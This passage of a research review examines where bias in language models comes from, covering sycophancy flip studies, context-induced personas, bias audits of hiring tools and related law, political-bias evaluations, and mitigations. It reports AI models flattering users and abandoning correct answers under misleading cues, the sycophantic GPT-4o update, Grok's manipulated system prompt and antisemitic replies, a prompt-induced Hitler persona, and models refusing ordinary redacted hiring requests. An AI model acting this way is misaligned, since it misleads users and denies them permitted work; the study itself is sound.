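Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion by comparing base models with their assistant versions in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added seven types of misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen wrongly. They counted an answer as flipped if the model was right without the cue and chose the cue's wrong answer with it.

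Four of the five base models had only 0.2% to 3.9% as many flips as their assistant versions, while Qwen2.5-7B had 152% as many. Comparing counts exaggerates the contrast because the base models answered far fewer questions correctly to begin with. The table instead shows rates calculated from the paper's totals, with flips as a share of all cases in which the model either flipped or kept its correct answer.

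| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 7% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 24% |

The difference remains large in the first four models. For OLMo 2, the researchers also tested the published versions from each stage of post-training. Most of the change came at the first stage, training on example answers, where the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% of all questions the model had answered correctly without the cue.

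Qwen's developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. The base model may therefore have learned assistant habits during pretraining, though the study couldn't test this. If so, pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separate sources of bias in newer models.

### Looking for a hidden tendency in the base model

A base model might register a cue internally without acting on it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues looked for this with a *base probe*. In an assistant model, they could average the activations for prompts where the model flipped, subtract the average for prompts where it resisted, and use the difference as a direction that predicts flipping. Most base models flipped too rarely for this, so the researchers borrowed the labels from the assistant:

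1. They sorted the prompts by whether the assistant version had flipped or resisted.
2. They gave the base model exactly the same prompts and recorded its activations.
3. They computed the direction from the base model's activations and checked whether it separated the two groups on a dataset they had held back.

The researchers measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen "flipped" prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen "resisted" one, where 0.5 means no separation. But the assistant may flip more often on hard questions, so a probe could succeed just by detecting difficulty. As a control, the researchers repeated the test without the cues. Only the improvement due to the cue counts as evidence of a hidden tendency.

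In the four base models that rarely flipped, separation improved by 0.01 to 0.09. The improvement was clearest when the user suggested an answer, where separation rose from 0.54 without the cue to 0.70 with it. For five of the other cue types, average separation rose only from 0.52 to 0.54.

In the assistants, the direction beat a random one by 0.20 to 0.31, which the researchers describe as three to five times the signal in the base models. This comparison somewhat favors the assistants, because the researchers subtracted the effect of question difficulty only for the base models. The probe would also miss a base model's tendency to give in if it did so on different questions from the assistant. Still, the results suggest that these four base models have little tendency to give in to most cues, even internally.

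### Why the two studies differ

The studies make different comparisons. All 12 cross-tuned models had received some later training, so grouping them can't reveal an effect that both collections share. Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it captures that effect, but can't show how much the result depends on the choice of base model.

One of the 32 biases shows how both conclusions can be right. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. These are the scores that Itzhak and colleagues report for valid arguments, averaged over three seeds for the trained models:

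| Base model | Before later training | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model had a significant bias, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute the bias to later training. Later training did bring out the bias, but its direction depended on the base model and hardly at all on the collection. The researchers chose this bias partly because its direction differed between the original assistants, so most other biases show a less clear pattern.

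The kinds of bias also differ, since many of the 32 are errors of judgement in invented business decisions, whereas the seven cues test whether a model abandons a correct answer. Some overlap, because anchoring also involves a misleading hint. The scoring differs as well, in that an average shift can register a small change in a numerical choice, but a flip requires the model's top answer to change.

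Base models are also hard to question because they may not treat a question as something to answer. When the prompt contained a misleading argument, most of the base models in the flip study rarely gave a readable answer letter, so that cue contributed almost nothing to their totals. Bladon and Bent (2026) had the same problem in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* when they asked seven pairs of base and assistant models which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The base version of Mistral gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that, in general, they can't tell whether post-training creates a national bias or makes an existing one measurable.

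Their result for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, because the base model nearly always gave a permitted answer. The base model was close to neutral about China, while the assistant favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The same base model followed misleading cues more often than the assistant did, so a single model can have one bias before post-training and another that appears only after it.

### Stereotypes and cue-following

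Gender stereotypes about jobs seem to come mainly from pretraining. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model picked each occupation when the pronoun was male. They compared a model's "intrinsic" bias, measured from how it continued the text, with its bias when prompted with a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models.

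The pattern of stereotypes was also almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average size of the bias fell slightly, from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon. By contrast, post-training greatly increased cue-following in four of the five model families.

A prompt can change the size of a bias even when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the multiple-choice prompt cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, and the correlation was still 0.94. Correlations were lower for some other groups, falling to 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality on a question-answering test.

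Text in the prompt can counteract a model's own tendency and even reverse the pattern, but the size of the effect depends on the model. When Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that people in stereotypically female jobs were all men and people in stereotypically male jobs were all women, the correlation went from 0.98 to −0.62. In Falcon, it fell only to 0.87.

Vo and colleagues found a similar division in the released stages of Olmo 3 7B. They called a repeated answer *deep* if it survived their everyday scenarios and *shallow* if it didn't. The share of questions with each kind was:

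| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| End of post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training mostly added answers that depend on the wording. The trained model had the same favourite answer as the pretrained one in 62% of the deepest cases and 21% of the shallowest. In the other 38% of the deepest cases the favourite was new, so post-training can also produce a stable bias. These preferences are harmless, though, and prejudices might behave differently.

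*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons associated with social bias stayed in almost the same layers across eight post-training versions of Olmo 3 7B. This doesn't conflict with the growth of shallow biases, because a bias can have more influence on answers even if its neurons stay in the same layers.

Finally, post-training can pass on biases from another model's pretraining. Developers often use a reward model, a language model trained to score answers, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, or connection with others. The pretrained models already had the same leanings. If a developer used a Gemma-based reward model to train a Llama assistant, some of Gemma's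 preferences might carry over, and someone comparing the model before and after post-training would attribute them to post-training.

### An experiment that would settle more

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of models as substitutes for human annotators, found that assistants had larger systematic errors than matched base models but much less random variation. It proposes keeping pretraining fixed and varying the post-training recipe. Combining this with cross-tuning would directly test both explanations.

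The experiment would train several base models of similar size and architecture, each with several recipes and at least three seeds. One recipe would teach only the format, using a few hundred neutral questions answered with a single letter. The researchers would then give every model, including the original base models, the same tests of stereotypes, judgement and misleading cues. They would measure how much each answer's probability shifts, which can reveal a tendency too weak to change the answer.

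| Result | Likely source of the bias |
|---|---|
| It appears after format training alone | Pretraining, hidden until the model could answer |
| It appears only after a full recipe and varies with the recipe | Post-training |
| It appears only after a full recipe, but its direction follows the base model | Both |

Format training could itself make a model more attentive to cues, so the first row would need a check with different formats. Tracing a bias to particular pretraining text would require pretraining otherwise identical models on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues avoided because it is expensive.

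### Context as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) puts a model's starting tendency and its context on a common scale by treating the model as if it were updating a belief about which character or pattern to follow. Training sets the prior, or starting odds. The context supplies evidence, and steering shifts the prior.

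In this invented example, each cue in the prompt triples a model's odds of giving a biased answer. One model starts with odds of 1 to 99 and another with odds of 1 to 9.

| Cues | Starting at 1 to 99 | Starting at 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | 75% |
| 4 | 45% | 90% |
| 5 | 71% | 96% |

After four cues, the first model's odds are 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%. The fifth cue raises them to 243 to 99, or 71%. The first cue adds only 2 percentage points and the fifth adds 26, though each cue triples the odds. A bias that seems to appear suddenly in a long prompt may therefore have been building steadily.

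The example also suggests that a weak disposition can be measured by how much context it takes to bring it out. A tester who asks a question 50 times without any cues will probably see no biased answers, whether the odds of one are 1 to 999 or 1 to 9,999. If each cue triples the odds, the chance of a biased answer reaches 50% after about six cues in the first case and about eight in the second.

### Checking the measure against real models

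Bigelow and colleagues tested their account mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked whether the model would say various statements, after up to 128 examples in which it had already answered as a certain kind of person, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They also steered the model towards or away from that character. Their formula for the odds *O* of an answer in character is

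log *O* = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*

Here *b* is the log of the starting odds, *N* is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. *m* is the strength of steering, and *a* converts it to the same scale. In the fitted formula, α allows each further example to count for less. The invented example corresponds to α = 0, where every cue counts equally.

This changes how a tester should read the number of cues. If α is 0.5 and the first cue still triples the odds, a tendency starting at 1 to 9 reaches 50% after four cues, and one starting at 1 to 99 takes about 18. If every cue tripled the odds, they would take two and just over four. A tester can still rank the two tendencies by the number of cues, but the second needs more than four times as many even though its starting log odds are only about twice as far from even.

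The number of cues needed also depends on how strong each cue is. A tendency that starts at odds of 1 to 9, with weaker cues that each multiply the odds by 1.7, also takes just over four cues to reach 50% when α is 0. It would look as weak as the one that started at 1 to 99. Bigelow and colleagues had this problem with narcissism, which needed more examples than the other characters and also responded less to mild steering. They suggest that the examples gave a weaker signal of narcissism, so needing more of them does not have to mean that the tendency started weaker.

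The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The researchers fitted the formula's four numbers separately for each character, so this result doesn't show that it can predict the response to a new one. The pattern also broke down under strong steering, which pushed answers towards chance. For traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87, and many biases that matter in practice are of this kind.

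### When facts in the prompt change the persona

Context can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers that didn't name him. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its score for acceptable answers to five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74.

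The facts contained no political opinions, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about Hitler in training. Similar lists about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds barely changed the model's persona, even with 90 facts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the persona changes only when the context points to a coherent character that the model already learned in pretraining.

They also tested how well context counteracts later training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then filled the prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost score on the unrelated questions after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. This supports using context to measure the strength of a trained tendency, since more training made the persona harder to override.

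However, the first few corrective examples sometimes made the persona more likely. The researchers think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the model's training data, and the format took effect before the content had much influence. A tester who stopped after four examples could have drawn the wrong conclusion, so the test needs a full curve over the number of examples and a control with neutral questions in the same format.

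The experiment also shows that context alone can produce a conditional bias. When the prompt mixed tagged Hitler facts with untagged assistant answers, Llama adopted the persona mainly for tagged questions. A bias that depends on a trigger therefore doesn't necessarily come from training, though training can also produce such biases.

### Using context to measure a disposition

To compare two models fairly, a tester should give both the same cues in increasing numbers and fit the starting odds and the strength of the evidence separately. Post-training could change either. The models in the flip study may have learned to give more weight to suggestions in a prompt without coming to prefer any particular wrong answer. They would then need little context to show almost any bias.

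Testing cues in opposite directions helps separate a specific bias from this general suggestibility. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a male candidate and each cue changes the odds by a factor of three. One cue towards men brings the odds to 9 to 1, but it takes three cues towards women to reach 9 to 1 in favour of a female candidate. A suggestible model without a preference would need the same number of cues in each direction. If the counts differ, the model is biased, either because it started with a preference or because it gives more weight to cues on one side.

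The method works only when the tester can add the influence in small, comparable steps. It would reveal little in the hiring experiment, where a single company description produced the racial gap. Applying the removal test to one part of the description at a time would be more useful there.

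## Auditing models and deployed systems

An employer that buys a screening tool can find out whether it treats applicants unequally, but only by testing the tool as set up for its own vacancies, not the model alone. A *model audit* tests one version of a model across many contexts, and can find a dispositional bias. A *system audit* tests the product as people use it, including the system prompt, documents, memory and the rule that turns the model's answers into decisions. A bias induced by one company's context will usually show up only in an audit of that company's system, because nobody else's test includes the same text.

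### Who can run each audit

Developers can audit their own models most easily. Outside researchers can do it too if the developer lets them choose an exact model version and write the system prompt. The public chat app is a poor substitute because it adds context researchers can't control.

To audit a deployed system, an auditor needs the company to provide the exact prompt its software assembles and the final decisions. Without this access, an outsider can still submit matched applications through the public form. This can reveal unequal treatment, but it is slow and won't show which component caused the unequal treatment.

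| | Model audit | System audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The developer or outside researchers | The deploying company, an auditor it hires, or a regulator with power to inspect |
| Access needed | A fixed model version and control of the system prompt | The full prompt as sent, documents, memory, settings and final decisions |
| Records to keep | Model version, date, settings, test prompts and raw answers | The same, plus dated copies of every system prompt and document set, and logs linking each decision to them |
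| Events that call for a new audit | New weights | New weights, a new system prompt, a new memory feature, new documents or a new user population |

A new user population belongs in the table even though the product stays the same, because different users bring different contexts. The average bias depends on the mix of contexts, as it did with positively and negatively worded questions about disability.

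Teams are unlikely to repeat a full audit after every edit to the system prompt. A quicker routine is to run a fixed set of matched pairs before and after each edit, and to order a full audit if the score changes by more than it varies across repeated runs of the old prompt.

### An impact ratio that changes with the prompt

Audits of hiring tools usually report an *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

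In a hypothetical example, an employer runs the same 1,000 résumés through a tool twice, once under names typical of group 1 and once under names typical of group 2. The employer does this with a bare prompt and again with the prompt it uses in practice.

| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 30% | 29% | 1 point | 0.97 |
| Employer's prompt | 30% | 23% | 7 points | 0.77 |

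A model audit that used only the bare prompt would pass this tool, but under the real prompt, group 2 gets 70 fewer interviews than group 1 for identical résumés. Running the bare prompt inside the employer's system is also a removal test, and it shows that the gap depends on something in the employer's text. As in the hiring experiment with company descriptions, that text may be bringing out a tendency the model already had.

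The ratio is easy to misread because it depends on how many people the tool selects. A 7-percentage-point gap gives a ratio of 0.92 when the selection rates are 90% and 83%, but 0.30 when they are 10% and 3%. An audit should report the selection rates as well.

It should also report the uncertainty. If the 30% and 23% came from separate groups of 1,000 real applicants, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.66 to 0.89. The difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8. With 200 applicants in each group, the interval would be about 0.55 to 1.07, which includes 1, or no difference. A ratio calculated from real applicants can also reflect differences in qualifications, and using matched résumés rules this out.

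One ratio also covers only one kind of decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most of them recommended lower pay for women. An employer that uses a tool for both hiring and pay decisions needs to audit both.

### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

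The usual benchmark for an impact ratio is 0.8, or four-fifths. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group whatever the employer intended. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it measures what the job requires. The benchmark has always been a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers of people.

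Federal agencies are withdrawing support for the guidelines. In June 2026 the Department of Justice concluded that the guidelines' approach is inconsistent with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations, effective 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, also plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared at the time of that report.

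Rescinding the guidelines leaves the Civil Rights Act in force. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, openly criticizes the administration's policy, but the point about the statute doesn't depend on that criticism. A ratio of 0.77 therefore remains a sensible reason to investigate and possible evidence in a lawsuit. The ratio has never been proof of illegal discrimination at 0.77 or of fairness at 0.81.

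### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has a rule on impact ratios that doesn't rely on the federal guidelines. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists its hiring decisions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

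The audit normally uses data from real hiring, so it includes the effects of the prompts employers were using. That could reveal the 0.77 in the example. But the city lets an employer rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each screen 1,000 applicants from each group. Nine select 30% of group 1 and 29% of group 2, and the tenth, because of its prompt, selects 30% and 23%. The pooled rate for group 2 is 28.4%, so the tenth employer could publish a ratio of 0.95.

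Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year, so an employer can rewrite its system prompt the day after one and wait months for the next. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.77 has complied, although the figure may expose it to a discrimination claim under other laws.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The state comptroller's office reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, while the city agency responsible had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In its audit, published in December 2025, the comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the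 agency reviewed companies' bias audits inadequately and did little proactive enforcement, but committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits could still pool several employers' figures, and changing a prompt still wouldn't trigger a new audit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring both kinds of audit. It classes software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must examine its data for bias and, before sale, test the system against measures set in advance to suit the intended use. After sale, the provider must carry out *post-market monitoring*, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the companies that use it. Those companies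 must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties have not started because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The delay for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

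Once the duties apply, monitoring could catch a bias that appears only with one customer's prompt, if the customer shares its data and the provider analyses customers separately. It is less clear whether a new prompt would trigger a new assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A provider that always expected customers to write their own prompts could argue that a new prompt doesn't qualify.

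An auditor also has to know or infer applicants' ethnicity to calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity, and EU data protection law treats that information as sensitive. The amendment eases this problem by extending the legal basis for some data processing meant to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The high-risk duties cover systems intended to influence elections or voting, but they would generally not cover an ordinary chatbot with a political slant.

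### US federal purchasing rules

The US government has addressed political slant in language models through its own purchases. A July 2025 executive order set two principles for the models that agencies buy, *truth-seeking* and *ideological neutrality*. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then issued a memo on how to apply them, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo covers any language model an agency procures, however the agency will deploy or modify it, except in national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

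Agencies must ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. The summary often includes test scores, but OMB doesn't require a bias test as part of this minimum. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the system prompts, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and details of any changes a reseller made. An agency that collects only the minimum could therefore miss a bias that comes from a reseller's system prompt.

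OMB also requires a process for agency staff to report outputs that violate the principles. This monitors the deployed system and will draw complaints about blatant slant. But each user sees only their own answer, so someone who receives a slightly less friendly answer than a colleague with different politics has nothing to compare it with.

Despite its name, the neutrality principle prohibits developers only from encoding partisan judgements intentionally, and it exempts judgements that the user prompts or can readily see. That wording does not easily cover a slant that emerges by accident in an unusual context.

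In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause applying these principles. Under the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could test a system "as deployed and configured for government users", which is a right to a system audit. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft defined separate roles for the model's developer and for the integrator that adapts the model with system prompts, document sources and guardrails. Those roles would have made it easier to refer a bias to the company able to fix it.

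According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA dropped the role definitions from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA also dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The OMB memo still binds agencies, so neutrality remains a policy requirement, although less of it remains in the contract language.

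Three parts of the final clause are relevant to context. The government may run automated tests for bias. The contractor must report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias. Where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed, the contractor must supply documentation and technical capability. An agency could use the clause to detect context-induced bias by testing the finished product with its own documents and typical requests. But agencies don't have to run such tests, and a contractor can report an increase in bias only if it measured bias before and after the change.

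### How laboratories test for political bias

An agency that asks for tests with paired political prompts could get very different evidence depending on the vendor. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such evaluations in late 2025, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI varied both the political slant of a question and its emotional charge. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, charged liberal and charged conservative. Another model graded each answer for five faults:

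- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The design lets an auditor separate slant from charge. These bias scores are invented, with 0 meaning no bias.

| | Mild | Charged | Effect of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Conservative | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 |

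Charged wording adds 0.11 on average, with 0.08 more on the liberal side than on the conservative side. An evaluation with only mild prompts would score both sides at 0.05 and miss the difference. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in its models, which stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts had more effect than strongly charged conservative ones.

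The result doesn't show that emotion alone caused the bias. A charged political question usually combines strong feeling with an accusation or a disputed premise, which also makes it a leading question. Testing prompts that express the same feeling without the accusation or premise ("I'm really upset about this") would separate the two effects. The asymmetry could also come from the prompts, if the liberal ones were more loaded.

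OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That average covers all traffic, most of which isn't political. If 1% of answers concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political answers showed signs of bias. The figure is useful for judging how often users encounter bias, but it is little help in predicting how ChatGPT will answer an angry user's political question.

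Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly varied the political slant of its prompts. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair made the same request from opposing sides. For example, one prompt asked for an argument for the Democratic approach to healthcare and the other for the Republican approach. A Claude model compared the two answers for depth, quality and willingness to help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

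Anthropic's pairs work like sending out the same résumé under two names, and they reveal unequal treatment that is hard to see in a single answer. But a model could be perfectly even-handed while flattering both sides equally, and it would score worse on OpenAI's measure for amplifying each user's slant. Anthropic didn't vary emotional charge systematically, so its scores don't measure whether a model stays even-handed when people are angry. Sending each pair in a calm and an emotionally charged version would combine the strengths of the two designs.

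In both cases, the company that ran the test used one of its own models as the grader. Messing found that the choice of grader can matter more than the wording of the prompt, which is a reason to repeat the grading with another company's model. Anthropic made this easier by publishing its prompts and grading method.

Both evaluations are closer to model audits than to system audits. They use prepared prompts rather than long conversations or a user's stored notes, and OpenAI left out web search, which can bring slanted articles into the context. An agency that connects one of these models to its own documents would need to rerun the prompts on the connected system.

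### GPT-4o and Grok

In 2025, two companies publicly diagnosed a bias in their models, one in the weights and one in the prompt. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

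OpenAI first edited the system prompt, late on 27 April, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began the lasting fix, replacing the model's weights with those of the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A new instruction can partly suppress a trained bias, so a prompt edit that helps doesn't prove that the prompt was the cause.

The release did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in trials with a small share of users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI also noted that stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. An audit of the new weights with empty memory would have understated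 the problem in those cases.

xAI's failures involved Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI reported that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to direct a particular answer on a political topic. This was a plain context-induced bias, since the added text supplied the direction. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, tightening the review of changes to them and setting up round-the-clock monitoring. It didn't need to retrain the model.

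In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said an update to software upstream of the bot had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, its engineers removed parts of the instructions, effectively one line at a time, and reran the bot. They identified instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post being answered, and to be engaging. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system.

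xAI called the July problem independent of the underlying model. That is only partly convincing. The instruction to match a post's tone explains why extremist posts drew extremist replies, but the instructions didn't mention Jews or Hitler. A different model might have refused to follow the tone that far. Giving the same instructions and posts to several models would show how much of the behaviour came from Grok's weights. If the others refused, deleting the lines would have fixed the product while leaving a conditional disposition in the model.

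An audit of the weights alone would not have predicted either Grok failure. A system audit would have had to examine the prompt as the software assembled it, because the July instructions arrived through an update elsewhere in the code. It would also have had to run within hours, because those instructions were active for less than a day, whereas a rule like GSA's gives a supplier seven days to report a change that increases bias.

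## Correcting bias while the model is running

The quickest way to correct a bias is to change the model's input, as xAI did when it deleted the faulty lines from Grok's instructions. A developer with access to the model's activations can also edit them while the model runs. Neither method changes the weights, so a trained bias can return as soon as someone removes the correction.

### Removing or rewriting the context

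Deleting the text that causes a context-induced bias removes the bias. If the bias is a conditional disposition, deleting the text that triggers it protects only the product whose text someone has edited. Deleting text has no effect on a dispositional bias.

Another option is to hide the attribute that the model reacts to. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the score by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of this difference, as expected, because the male and female versions were then identical. Redaction also didn't change the average score. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with the placeholder, so an employer should test redaction before relying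 on it.

A résumé can hint at a candidate's race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 12B each favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over candidates from two mostly white ones by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The colleges may differ in more than racial makeup, but an employer can't remove every such clue without also removing qualifications.

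Redaction also has to happen before the model sees the text. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each answer was, in log-odds, from the answer the same model gave when it had never seen race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85. They then added a redacted version to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that. Differences between groups were no longer significant, but the average distance grew to 7.25. Some of these shifts may not matter in practice, since a model that is almost certain can move a long way in log-odds without changing its answer.

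A fresh copy that reads only the redacted text can't react to what was removed. When Christian and Mazor gave the original model the copy's answer, the model usually adopted it. They also let models decide whether to consult a copy, but GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told not to discriminate. The software should therefore redact the text itself.

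Starting a fresh session with memory off removes any bias that came from the conversation or from stored notes, but it also discards useful information. Ding and colleagues found that models continuing a coding task used their tools more accurately with the long history than without it. Many coding products automatically shorten that history by replacing older turns with a summary, but this did not reliably reverse the drift away from the usual assistant manner. A short scripted exchange, which reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of answer, reversed the drift in nearly all the models measured. Results from placebo exchanges suggested that the interruption itself may account for much of the effect. Nobody measured whether social bias also fell.

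### Instructions to be fair

An instruction to be fair takes almost no effort to add, and in simple tests it seems to work. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity, on 111 real résumés from information technology. They then made the task more realistic in stages. The table shows how many percentage points more often the commercial models chose Black candidates than white ones, averaged over the four instructions.

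| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes/no answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With Meta's company details | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| With company details and brief written reasoning | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With company details, reasoning and a "top 10%" rule | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The rule told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of the profession. Karvonen and Marks conclude that written reasoning eliminated the bias until they added this rule. Gemini's results fit this conclusion, but GPT-4o still had a 4-point gap with reasoning, and the rule hardly changed that gap. In the Claude column, the first two rows are for Claude 4 Sonnet and the last two are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody under the rule.

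Across all the models, average gaps reached 12 points. Women usually gained less than Black candidates, but with the rule in place, GPT-4o favoured women by about 8 points.

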